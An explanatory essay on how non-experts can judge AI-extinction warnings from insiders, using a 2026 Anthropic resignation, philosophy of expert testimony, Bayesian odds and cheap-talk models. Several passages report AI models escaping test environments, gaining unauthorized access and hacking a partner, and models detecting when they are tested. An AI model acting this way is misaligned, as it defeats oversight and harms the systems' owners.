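# How Non-Experts Can Weigh AI Risk Warnings from Industry Insiders

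## Why are insiders' warnings about AI hard to weigh?

Since 2023, people who build advanced artificial intelligence have repeatedly warned that it could cause a catastrophe, including human extinction. Few of the citizens, journalists and legislators who hear these warnings can judge the technical arguments. Judging the speakers is easier, but most of them gain or lose something if the public believes them.

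The problem became front-page news in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. He wrote on X that AI's own developers "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10 percent, according to *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026). Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and critics saw the warnings as advertising. Richard Seymour's article in Jacobin was titled *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). Ten weeks after the resignation, Anthropic (2026) announced a price of $83 a share. *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations,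 markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026) reported that the sale raised $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion.

### Access and stakes

An insider is someone whose knowledge comes from working, now or in the past, in the industry a warning is about. A non-expert is anyone who cannot assess the technical evidence directly, including most legislators and journalists. A stake is anything a speaker gains or loses if people believe the warning. Stakes may be financial (shares, salary, sales) or ideological (convictions, standing in a movement), and one person's stakes can conflict. For example, an employee whose shares rise when people talk about how powerful the technology is may also lose their job for talking about its dangers.

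The jobs that give AI insiders access to information also tend to give them a stake in the industry. The big laboratories work with unreleased models weeks before the public sees them, and with early training data on future models months in advance. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* pointed out that their staff are therefore often warning about progress that neither the public nor the government can see. Two years earlier, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had described the same imbalance in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues, 2024). They wrote that AI companies held substantial non-public information about their systems' capabilities and the adequacy of their safeguards. The companies had only weak obligations to share some of it with governments and none to share it with civil society, while broad confidentiality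 agreements kept employees quiet. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, which protected their careers but also prevented readers from finding out what those six had worked on or what they owned.

Resigning does not cleanly separate an insider's access to information from their financial stake. A researcher who leaves may give up the salary and some of the shares, but immediately loses access to new models, and knowledge that was weeks or months ahead of the public's soon goes out of date. Academics and officials who never worked at a laboratory may own no AI shares, but they mostly have to work from what the companies choose to release. Saunders (2024), a former OpenAI employee, told US senators that he had resigned because he "lost faith" that the companies would make responsible decisions by themselves. He asked for independent oversight and mandatory transparency, which would give legislators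 evidence that did not depend on trusting him.

Until such evidence exists, a listener faces the problem Axios described in September. It called the warnings "impossible to validate or appraise" but also thought it reckless not to take them seriously, given what the speakers had seen.

### Competence, sincerity and accuracy

Arguments about these warnings usually fail to separate whether the speaker is competent, whether the speaker is sincere, and whether the warning is true. Competence is specific to a subject. Someone who is excellent at training large models may have no special skill at predicting how governments, armies and rival firms will behave, and a forecast of extinction depends partly on what they do. Sincerity doesn't settle whether a warning is true either, since an expert who believes it can be wrong, and someone who repeats it only to sell a product can be right.

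Much of the September testimony was only about sincerity. Coxon insisted that the warning was "not a marketing stunt". Hubinger repeated the word "earnestly". Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising highly capable systems, added that more senior employees were generally more concerned. Even if all three described AI developers' beliefs correctly, a reader still has to ask whether those beliefs are accurate. The greater concern among senior employees is hard to interpret because they have generally seen more, but they also tend to own more shares and to have spent longer among colleagues who share the fear. Coxon also said that executives and senior researchers voiced fears in private that they toned down for the press. Open Magazine's *‘AI could kill us all’* noted that outsiders have no independent way to verify this.

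Critics also mostly questioned whether the warnings were sincere. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's top AI adviser, had accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to win regulation that would sideline its competitors. The academic Gary Marcus said that talk of a slowdown at the two companies sounded like "pre-IPO marketing", meaning publicity before a company first sells shares to the public. The Star's *OpenAI, Anthropic warn of AI dangers* (2026) reported both criticisms in June, three months before Coxon resigned.

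Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, makes a subtler argument in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026). He argues that a warning of extinction advertises the product, "intentional or not", because a technology that could wipe out civilization can surely handle some office email. He seems right that a warning can be both an alarm and an advertisement, but this weakens the charge of bad faith. If a warning advertises the product whether or not the speaker intends it to, the advertising effect is no evidence that the speaker is lying, and still less that the danger is imaginary.

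Marcus raised a different objection in September. According to The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it*, he said he knew of no realistic scenario for actually killing all humans. This objection concerns the warning's accuracy, so a defender has to answer it with a scenario, and anyone's shareholdings are irrelevant.

### Facts, judgements and forecasts

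Warnings also differ in how far anyone can check them. Reports of concealed facts, such as "the company hid this test result", are the easiest to check because they concern specific events. A court or regulator can demand logs and emails and question colleagues, so a speaker who made the story up runs a real risk of exposure. A non-expert can learn that managers hid the result without understanding the test.

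A judgement about present practice is harder to weigh. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, he wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes this line alongside Coxon's. Parts of Leike's claim can be checked, such as how many people worked on safety, how much computing time they got, and whether managers skipped reviews. But whether safety took a back seat depends on how much safety work would have been enough, and two honest colleagues could read the same documents and disagree about that.

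Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent is a forecast of an unprecedented event, and no document could confirm it. If the true chance is 10 percent, humanity has a 90 percent chance of surviving the decade, so survival in 2036 would be only slight evidence against the forecast. If the forecast came true, nobody would be left to check it. Insiders and outsiders can also understand the number differently. AI researchers use the term p(doom) for a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. Inside a laboratory, a p(doom) of 10 percent can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about a new technology, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, while outsiders hear something closer to an airline's safety chief announcing the odds of a crash.

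Actual warnings mix these kinds, and listeners often mistake one for another. Sacks demanded that Anthropic pause its share sale until someone could investigate "the claims of the whistleblower", which would make sense if Coxon had reported hidden misconduct, but he had reported very little. In an interview for Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Coxon said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was worried about the future, since companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners". Fortune (2026) complained that he had shared no screenshots, emails or specific examples. That complaint would almost discredit a report of misconduct, but it only partly applies to a forecast, because no one can document events that haven't happened yet.

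Any observer of any industry could infer that competitive pressure leads companies to cut corners, so Coxon's time inside the laboratories adds little to that argument. His access counted for more when he described the present. He told Axios that models now detect when researchers are testing them, and called this a daily fact of the work. Other people with access to the models can test that claim.

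The law draws a similar line. Hilton and colleagues observed that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. An employee with a well-founded fear about the next generation of models may therefore have no legal protection, while one with proof of a crime has some.

People may distrust a report even when it is easy to check. *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* (Huamani, 2026) recalls that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face, one of the company's partners. Some people called that a marketing stunt too. Platformer, a technology newsletter, replied that OpenAI had failed to notice the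 attack for several days and that law enforcement had become involved. "Follow the money" is a fair reminder to check whether a speaker has a stake, but it doesn't help people weigh warnings if they apply it identically to an incident with a police inquiry and to a guess about the next ten years.

### How much a warning should move a listener

Probability theory has a simple rule for revising a belief when new evidence comes in, and the rule is easiest to use with odds. A probability of 5 percent is the same as odds of 1 to 19: one chance that the claim is true against nineteen that it is false. The rule is

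new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio is how many times likelier the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

Suppose an employee says that an AI company hid a dangerous test result, and a reader had previously put the probability of this at 5 percent, or odds of 1 to 19. Assume there is a 30 percent chance that some employee would say so in public if the company did hide a result, and a 5 percent chance that someone would say so even if it hid nothing, out of misunderstanding, a grudge or a wish for attention. The likelihood ratio is 30 divided by 5, or 6, which changes the odds to 6 to 19. One person's claim has raised the probability from 5 percent to 24 percent, though the reader still should not be convinced.

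An employee's stake in a warning matters because it can make false alarms more likely. If employees profit from such stories, the chance of hearing one when nothing is wrong might be 15 percent instead of 5. The ratio then falls to 2, and the reader's estimate rises from 5 percent to a little under 10. If employees would tell the story just as often whether or not something was wrong, the ratio is 1 and the estimate stays at 5 percent.

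If insiders' warnings are worthless as evidence, the reader's estimate stays at 5 percent. It would fall only if insiders were more likely to sound the alarm when there is no danger than when there is. People who dismiss warnings as marketing often overlook this. Even if they are entirely right, the reader can set the warnings aside but has gained no reason to think AI is safe.

Publicity also has a likelihood ratio close to 1, because repetition amplifies a false warning as readily as a true one. Coxon's post drew more than 100 million views within days, while Leike's, which Lichtenberg calls nearly identical, drew 6.1 million in 2024. Lichtenberg explains the difference using the work of the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who describe how a belief can come to seem plausible simply because people keep repeating it.

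Both terms in the formula are hard to estimate for a forecast of extinction. The old odds ideally rest on a base rate, meaning how often claims of a given kind turn out true, but no one has a record of past extinctions by technology to count. The likelihood ratio depends on how many AI researchers would sincerely foresee catastrophe even if none was coming. Many might, if the field attracts people who already hold the fear or if years among like-minded colleagues produce it, and then even perfect sincerity would be weak evidence. Sincerity is much stronger evidence if the fear grew out of what researchers saw their models do. An outsider can't tell from the posts on X which of these is closer to the truth, and philosophers such as Alvin Goldman and Alexander Guerrero have looked for other signs to use instead.

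A rational person believes such a warning in proportion to the evidence they can get, which may mean neither accepting nor dismissing it. A careful person may decide the warning has a 3 percent chance of being right, or 15 percent, or may only be able to give an uncomfortably wide range. Two careful people who start with different odds will still disagree after hearing the same testimony. The evidence people can get also depends on their position, so a senator who could demand the test results but doesn't has less excuse for a vague opinion than a voter who has only the news.

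Many Americans already hold this kind of mixed view. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Quinnipiac University poll published three weeks after Coxon resigned, found that 73 percent of adults were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. At least 47 percent must therefore have held both opinions. The two are compatible because someone who gives the executives' word no weight may still have other reasons to worry.

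## What can a non-expert judge instead of the technical evidence?

A person who can't judge an expert's reasoning may still be able to judge the expert. In Plato's *Charmides*, Socrates wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from someone who only pretends to be one. The philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argued in *Epistemic Dependence* that laypeople's reliance on experts is "blind". They may learn true things, but they lack the expert's reasons for believing them. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, notes Hardwig's remark that he himself believed many things for which he had no evidence. On this view, a voter who believes Evan Hubinger's forecast of extinction and a voter who shares Gary Marcus's doubts are equally unable to tell who is right, and whichever of them is right is so by luck.

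Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replied that a listener can lack an expert's reasons and still have reasons to think that the expert has good ones. A listener who could never prove a sophisticated mathematical theorem still has more reason to believe it when a mathematics professor states it than when a nine-year-old does. Or suppose a driver resting with closed eyes hears a man describe the passing cars, then looks up and sees that the man is wearing a blindfold. The driver has learned nothing new about the cars but no longer has a reason to believe the descriptions. Almassi also rejects Hardwig's claim that laypeople have no evidence, while accepting that they depend on experts. The remaining dispute is over how good this evidence about experts is and how easily someone can fake it.

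### Goldman's five sources of evidence

Goldman lists five things a listener can look at: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, other experts' appraisals of their competence, their interests and biases, and their track records.

Arguments are the hardest of these to use. Goldman divides the statements in an expert's argument into esoteric ones, which only experts can check, and exoteric ones, which anyone can check, either immediately or later. "The company released the model before finishing the safety tests it had promised" is exoteric once the documents are public. "An AI with goals of its own would resist attempts to switch it off" is esoteric, although it contains no technical words. Non-experts can easily miss that they can't check a statement like this, because they understand every word.

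An argument directly justifies a listener's belief if the listener can see that the premises are true and support the conclusion. Arguments about superhuman AI rarely do this for non-experts, because at least one decisive premise is usually something only an expert can check. Goldman thinks an argument can also justify belief indirectly. Suppose one expert answers every objection while her opponent leaves several unanswered. The best explanation may be that she knows more. If so, her conclusion is more likely to be right, even if the listener can't tell whether any of her answers is correct.

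But a trained speaker can imitate this. Guerrero, in *Living with Ignorance in a World of Experts*, points out that a good coach would teach an expert to respond confidently to every objection, even those the expert can't answer. Goldman accepts that speed and fluency are unreliable signs. Grundmann, in *Experts*, doubts that debating skill deserves much weight, because a quack may perform as well as a real expert or better. Written exchanges are somewhat safer, since a reader can go back and check whether a reply addresses the objection.

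Many people never see the exchange, only a quotation in a news story. Drawing on his experience as a science journalist, Time (2025) writes in *How to think about journalism in a world of experts* that reporters often lack the competence to assess what experts tell them. He cites the media scholar Matt Carlson, who argues that reporters use quotations as evidence, which spares them from deciding whether the quoted claim is true. Readers who trust a newspaper to have checked an insider's warning may therefore be relying on a reporter who couldn't check it either.

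Agreement is easier to observe. In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and industry leaders, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). Anyone can count the signatures, but it is much harder to find out how the signatories came to their view. Goldman shows that further opinions add nothing unless people formed them at least partly independently, so a thousand followers who believe whatever their guru says add nothing to the guru's word. A group with a stake in the issue can also manufacture agreement. According to Guerrero, some industries have created their own institutions and "peer-reviewed" journals to support the experts they prefer.

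Goldman treats degrees, professional accreditation and work experience as appraisals by other experts, and these are usually easy to look up. Two of the signatories in 2023, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, had won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. But sham institutions can hand out worthless credentials, and some professional rankings rate anyone willing to pay as excellent. Guerrero also describes a subtler problem, in which people mistake a real credential in one subject for a credential in another. In the AI debate, they can treat a prize for work on neural networks as a credential in forecasting.

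Goldman counts an expert's interests among the facts that are easier for non-experts to learn, and these interests matter. He cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organizations reached unfavorable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. The researchers may not have lied, because interests can also distort sincere opinions. But some interests are hard to see. Levy (2024) notes in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* that clever sponsors make sure their money isn't obviously corrupting. A whole field may also share a bias. Goldman's example is a research community that habitually exaggerates its evidence to outsiders to win funding. If AI laboratories did this, looking up one researcher's shareholdings would not reveal it.

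Goldman thinks that track records may be the best evidence, because non-experts can eventually check some claims that only experts can assess at first. In 2001, only an astronomer could have worked out whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who repeatedly gets such things right probably has knowledge that others lack, especially if each question had so many possible answers that guessing would rarely have worked. Once a few experts have proved themselves, listeners also have some reason to trust the people those experts train and recommend.

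Good track records are scarce. Guerrero warns that the information available about many experts is patchy and often comes from their own efforts to manage their image. Grundmann adds that many disciplines make no predictions that a layperson could check. Levy points out that a driver can tell that new brake pads work, but this is poor evidence that the old ones needed replacing. AI warnings raise a similar problem. If a company delays a model because of a warning and nothing bad happens, outsiders can't tell whether the delay prevented a disaster or there was never any danger. Insiders' shorter-term predictions about what models will be able to do are a more promising source of a track record.

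### Tests for someone with a web browser

Goldman's list leaves open how much of it an ordinary person could realistically check. Anderson (2011), in *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, therefore looked for tests that someone with a high-school education and web access could apply to scientists.

To assess expertise, she ranks people in seven levels. Laypeople are at the bottom, followed by people with a science degree and then scientists from other fields. Above them are scientists trained in the field, those who regularly publish in it, those whose findings other researchers build on, and finally its leaders. A person's testimony carries more weight at each level, and the increases are largest among active researchers.

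Anderson judges honesty by checking for conflicts of interest, past plagiarism or faked data, misleading use of statistics or quotations, and persistent misrepresentation of opponents. She also checks for epistemic responsibility, which means being accountable to others who know the subject. Scientists fail this test if they refuse to share data for no good reason, avoid peer review, or take their ideas to the press before making their case to other experts. They also fail if they show what she calls dialogic irrationality, which means they keep repeating a claim after someone has publicly refuted it, without answering the refutation.

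She illustrates it with a person who denies evolution and says that there are no transitional fossils between species. A paleontologist replies with a series of fossils leading from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denier repeats that there are no transitional fossils. An onlooker needs no biology to notice that this isn't an answer. But if the denier had falsely said that two of the animals in the series were reptiles, that would have had the form of an answer, and the onlooker couldn't have faulted it with this test, which can only be used to identify people who ignore their critics.

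Anderson applied her tests to climate change, where scientists publish openly and an international panel reviews their findings. The tests fit AI insiders less well. Jacob Coxon announced his fears on X, which counts against him by her standards. But she faults only people who withhold data without good reason, so an employee bound by a confidentiality agreement may deserve no blame, even though the listener still doesn't have the data. Her ladder of expertise also relies heavily on publications and citations, so it has no obvious place for an engineer who has worked with unreleased models and published little.

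Anderson advises laypeople to suspend judgment until trustworthy experts reach a consensus. AI researchers have no consensus on extinction, but suspending judgment does not mean treating the probability as zero. In a 2023 survey that Kestin and Soares cite, 1,321 researchers estimated the probability that future AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment. Their median answer was 5 percent and their mean was 16.2 percent, which suggests that a minority gave much higher figures.

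### Experts who have something to gain

Anderson counts a conflict of interest as one reason to trust a witness less, and Guerrero focuses on cases where listeners should expect one. He uses the term "strategic expertise" when an expert knows far more than the listener, both know this, and their interests differ enough to give the listener some reason for doubt. His examples include salespeople, politicians seeking votes, and doctors who want a patient to accept that a bad outcome was just bad luck. AI insiders clearly fit this description, so a listener has to take seriously the possibility that they are lying, though fitting the description doesn't imply that they are.

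Guerrero thinks non-experts may need to answer four questions about such a witness:

- Is this person an expert in this particular subject?
- Is this person more of an expert than a rival who disagrees?
- Does this person believe that the testimony is the truest thing they could say on the topic?
- Is this particular statement likely to be accurate?

One piece of evidence seldom answers all four questions. Coxon's job at Anthropic is good evidence that he understands how companies build models, and his resignation bears on whether he believes his own warning. Neither shows whether he is a better forecaster than Marcus, or whether "before the decade is out" is roughly the right date.

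Many philosophers think that people may believe what others tell them, such as a stranger's directions, unless they have a special reason for doubt. Guerrero argues that strategic settings supply such a reason. He also appeals to the common view that a person knows something only if they couldn't easily have been wrong about it. Suppose a listener believes an insider's truthful report of a danger. If another insider could easily have told the same story falsely for personal gain, and the listener couldn't have distinguished the two, then the listener is right only by luck. Guerrero compares testimony in these settings to perception in a house of mirrors. He concludes that it doesn't justify belief when the listener does nothing to investigate it.

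Guerrero's conclusion is about outright belief. A bare warning can still raise a listener's estimate if it is more likely to be given when it is true than when it is false, but his argument is a good reason to keep investigating.

The usual remedy for conflicts of interest is disclosure, which Guerrero considers necessary but overrated. It works when a sponsor pays a witness to make a claim regardless of whether it is true, because a listener who learns of the payment can ignore the testimony. Most cases are less clear-cut. Experts want prestige, influence and agreement as well as money, so a complete disclosure would list something for almost everyone. Listeners often know about the interest already, as they do when dealing with a car salesman. A list of interests also doesn't show whether someone is an expert. If every witness in the AI debate disclosed all their interests, a voter could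 confirm that they all had stakes but still not know whom to believe.

Guerrero would prefer a public database of experts that recorded their credentials, past successes and failures, and any evidence of dishonesty. Legislators could then pick witnesses from it at random, so that nobody could select only those with convenient opinions. He also favors arrangements that make experts share the listener's risk. For example, the officials responsible for protecting China Southern Airlines' computers from the millennium bug were reportedly aboard a flight as the year 2000 began. Such an arrangement would be hard to copy for AI warnings, because developers who wrongly call AI safe already share everyone else's risk of extinction, while someone who raises a false alarm faces no such danger from being wrong.

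### Should people ignore motives and read the arguments?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want people to stop arguing about motives. On the book's website, in *Isn’t this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*, they point out that whether talking about a danger is profitable doesn't determine whether the danger is real. They "beg" readers to ask instead whether anyone could create an AI that would stay friendly after surpassing human intelligence.

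They are right that the executives' motives don't affect how a machine would behave. But the question they give readers, though plainly worded, is esoteric, because answering it requires knowing how training shapes a model's goals and whether those goals would survive a large increase in ability. A reader who finds the book's answer convincing has mostly learned that it is convincing to laypeople. Grundmann argues that this is poor evidence, since laypeople often find true scientific theories completely counterintuitive.

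Yudkowsky and Soares don't rely on arguments alone either. The same page mentions a Nobel laureate, the world's most cited living scientist, whistleblowers and hundreds of worried researchers. It also says that some people, including the two of them, warned about AI years before today's companies existed and had "zero corporate incentives" to do so. These appeals to credentials, agreement and interests are reasonable, and non-experts probably can't do without them. But people with no corporate incentive can still have an ideological stake, and someone who has argued for a view for years would lose standing if it proved wrong.

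Reading the arguments still helps a non-expert find out exactly where the two sides disagree. Sometimes the disputed point can be judged without technical knowledge. According to the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Sam Altman wrote in 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. When he addressed Congress in 2023, he listed concerns such as privacy and disinformation but did not mention that threat. Anyone can compare the two texts to help judge how candid Altman was with Congress, but the comparison doesn't settle whether he was right in 2015.

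### How newcomers responded at Harvard

A survey at Harvard University gives some idea of what happens when non-experts do engage with the arguments. On March 11, 2026, Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk there on why advanced AI threatens human extinction. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then spoke with him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments he had collected beforehand. Audience questions took another 13 minutes.

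Kestin and Soares polled the audience anonymously before and after the event. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed both surveys. The main question was how likely AI was to cause extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven ranges, from under 5 percent to above 95 percent.

The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Most people gave the same answer twice, but 29 moved up and 6 moved down. Those who had known least about the topic moved most:

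| Familiarity before the event | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (self-described) | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

(The table omits one person who had heard nothing about the topic.)

Those with little familiarity also became more confident. Their confidence rose by 0.80 on a five-point scale, compared with 0.30 for the whole group. Kestin and Soares take the rise as a sign that people had updated their beliefs and gained clarity. But hearing a persuasive speaker would also naturally make people more confident, whether or not he was right.

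Before the event, familiarity had no significant relationship with people's estimates. Afterwards, the less familiar tended to give higher estimates than the more familiar. If newcomers had moved more only because they had more to learn, their estimates should have ended up close to those of the more familiar, but they ended up higher. This is a reason for caution about how convincing an argument feels on first hearing, but not a strong one, because the correlation was weak and the downward movement among experts came from just two people.

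The survey also can't show how the wider public would respond. People chose to attend an event with an alarming title, and even before it began their median estimate was around 50 percent. That was ten times the AI researchers' estimate in 2023, although the researchers' question did not ask them to assume that companies would go ahead unimpeded. No comparison group heard an equally skilled speaker argue that the danger was small. Soares was the main speaker and co-wrote both the book and the study.

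### Do the criteria themselves require expertise?

Levy argues that non-experts can't apply Goldman's and Anderson's criteria in the disputes where they most need help, though he accepts that the criteria point to real signs of reliability. Anyone can find out that most climate scientists agree, but those who reject their findings reply that the agreement comes from groupthink. To settle that, a listener would have to know how much scientists in that field ought to rely on each other. Conflicts of interest raise the same problem. Climate sceptics may take money from industry, but they answer that climate scientists depend on grants and prestige, and judging which pressure distorts more takes knowledge of how the field works.

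Experts who pass judgment on questions outside their field are doing what philosophers call epistemic trespassing, and philosophers generally regard the results as unreliable. Levy argues that a non-expert who chooses between experts is doing much the same thing with even less preparation. In his view, people use the criteria for judging experts to extend trust they already have. A *New York Times* reader and a Fox News viewer both notice an expert's title and institution, and both trust their news source to have chosen someone reliable. They reason the same way but may reach opposite conclusions because they started out trusting different sources. Levy therefore wants to improve the environment in which people form beliefs. When trade grew too anonymous for personal reputation to protect buyers, societies developed trade associations and stock exchanges, and he thinks knowledge now needs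 similar institutions.

Grundmann agrees that most of the signs available to laypeople are weak, but thinks laypeople can rely on two facts together: that someone belongs to a properly functioning scientific community, and that most of its members agree. A community functions properly if, among other things, it is open to different views, its members compete openly, and it resists outside pressure. Grundmann thinks laypeople should withdraw their trust if they learn that it has violated these standards. This may well answer Levy on climate change, but it gives much less support to AI insiders, who have worked for companies that sell the technology and keep much of what they know about it confidential.

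Levy's argument also has less force against someone who only wants to adjust a probability, since a sign too weak to identify the right expert can still justify a modest adjustment. The objection that non-experts are trespassing when they accept an insider's warning applies equally when they dismiss it as marketing.

His least convincing claim is that if exoteric records could settle a dispute, people would usually have used them already. This is plausible for climate change, which people have argued about for decades. But the public argument about AI is much younger, and insiders keep making claims about the next generation of models that anyone can check a year or two later.

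### Fields where only experts can recognize experts

Those comparisons help only if skill at short-term predictions carries over to predictions of catastrophe. Without that connection, AI risk may be what Nguyen, in *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, calls a cognitive island, a field in which it takes expertise to recognize other experts. People without expertise have no test for it in such a field, and the field has no link to another where they do have one. Morality and the appreciation of art are plausible examples. The danger is a runaway echo chamber, in which people with poor judgment choose poor experts, whose teaching then makes their judgment worse. Someone who already finds AI doom plausible, or already finds it silly, might choose guides who reinforce that view.

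Nguyen calls a field an island if laypeople can't test who is good at it and it has no links to fields where tests exist. Building AI is not an island because, as Levy himself points out, a person who has no idea how a language model works can still tell whether ChatGPT is working or producing nonsense. Forecasting extinction meets the first condition, but whether it meets the second is debatable. It has links to testable fields, such as building models and predicting what the next ones will do, but someone could excel at both and still misjudge how a superhuman system would behave. Nguyen thinks people on an island have fewer resources and face greater risks, but are not helpless. The same seems true of non-experts judging extinction forecasts, since an insider's success at related tasks is a reason to listen to them, though a weaker reason to accept their estimate of the chance of extinction.

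The table below scores each criterion by how far a non-expert can currently apply it to AI warnings.

| Criterion | Score | What a non-expert can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments that anyone can check directly | Partly available | Some premises concern public documents and events, but the decisive ones about superhuman AI are esoteric. |
| Replies to critics | Available | Both sides argue in public. A skilled debater can seem better informed than a real expert. |
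| Agreement among experts | Partly available | Surveys and joint statements exist, but they don't reveal how independently people formed their views. |
| Credentials | Available | They are good evidence of skill at building AI and much weaker evidence of skill at forecasting its effects on society. |
| Interests and biases | Partly available | Employers are usually known. Shareholdings and the strength of someone's convictions often aren't. |
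| Record of honesty | Partly available | Anyone can compare a person's public statements over time, but not what they say in private. |
| Openness to checking by other experts | Partly available | Companies release some of their findings and keep others confidential, especially about unreleased models. |
| Track record on short-term predictions | Partly available | Many claims become checkable within a year or two, if someone collects them. |
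| Track record on predicting AI catastrophe | Missing | No such catastrophe has happened, so nobody has a record of predicting one. |
| Consensus in an open, independent science | Missing | Researchers' estimates of extinction differ widely, and much of the evidence is inside companies. |

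## How much should a stake lower trust, and can it ever raise it?

Ignoring every insider who stands to gain or lose from a warning would mean ignoring nearly everyone who has seen the evidence. It is more useful to ask how an insider's stake changes the likelihood ratio, which is how much more likely the warning is if the danger is real than if it isn't. The answer depends on how insiders come to believe in a danger and which of them then speak.

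Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5 percent chance that an unreleased AI system is seriously dangerous. If the danger is real, an insider has a 60 percent chance of coming to believe in it. If it isn't, the chance that an insider believes in it is still 10 percent, because people misread evidence. Half of the insiders who believe in the danger warn the public, and the rest keep quiet. All the numbers in this example are illustrative, because nobody has measured them for AI insiders.

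If only believers warn, the chance that an insider warns is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 when the danger is real and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 when it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 6, the same as for the hidden test result, so the listener's estimate again rises from 5 percent to 24 percent.

Now suppose that warnings attract investors, and that 30 percent of the insiders who don't believe in the danger warn anyway. The chances of a warning become

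danger real: 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.42

no danger: 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.32

The ratio falls to about 1.3, and the estimate rises only to about 6.5 percent.

Even much less insincerity than this would weaken a warning. If 5 percent of non-believers warned for gain, the estimate would reach 15 percent instead of 24. When there is no danger, nine insiders in ten are non-believers, so that 5 percent would produce almost as many false alarms as honest mistakes do. If half of the non-believers warned, they would be as likely to speak as the believers, and a warning would be worthless as evidence. If more than half did, a warning would count slightly against the danger. This could happen if sincere employees kept quiet for fear of losing their jobs while opportunists spoke freely.

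Deciding how much to discount a warning therefore takes more than knowing the size of the speaker's shareholding. A listener also has to guess how often people in the speaker's position would give the warning if they didn't believe it, and compare that with how often they would give it if they did.

### What a biased adviser can convey by talk alone

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for statements that a speaker can make without giving anything up and that the listener can't verify. The standard analysis, Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), shows that a biased adviser can still convey some information, but only in broad categories.

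A simple version of their model rates danger from 0 to 1, and the listener considers every level equally likely. The insider knows the true level, t. The listener wants to respond with exactly that much caution, while the insider wants a response of t + b, where b is the size of the bias. Suppose b is 0.1 and the true level is 0.4. If the listener took reports at face value, the insider would report 0.5. A listener who knew about the bias would subtract 0.1, so the insider would report 0.6, the listener would subtract more, and exact numbers would soon be meaningless.

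But suppose the insider says only "low" or "high", with the border between them at some level a. A listener who hears "low" responds with the middle of the low range, a/2, and one who hears "high" responds with the middle of the high range, (1 + a)/2. The categories hold up only if an insider who sees a danger exactly at the border has no preference between the two responses. The insider's ideal response, a + b, must then lie halfway between them:

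a + b = ½ × [a/2 + (1 + a)/2], which gives a = ½ − 2b

With a bias of 0.1, the border between "low" and "high" is at 0.3. An insider who sees a danger of 0.25 would like a response of 0.35. Saying "low" produces a response of 0.15, and saying "high" produces 0.65, which is further from what the insider wants. The insider tells the truth because exaggerating would cause too much alarm. A smaller bias of 0.02 allows up to five categories. With a bias of 0.25 or more, the listener learns nothing.

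If AI insiders behave roughly this way, a listener can learn from a mildly biased insider that a danger is serious rather than trivial, but should give little weight to whether the stated probability is 10 or 20 percent.

MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) explains that talk can reveal everything the adviser knows when adviser and listener want the same thing, but conveys nothing useful when their interests are directly opposed. Talk is also uninformative when the adviser wants as much alarm as possible whatever the truth, because no exaggeration would then go too far for the adviser. People who dismiss AI warnings as marketing are in effect claiming that insiders are in this position. That claim seems too strong for a company that wants to impress customers but doesn't want governments to ban its product.

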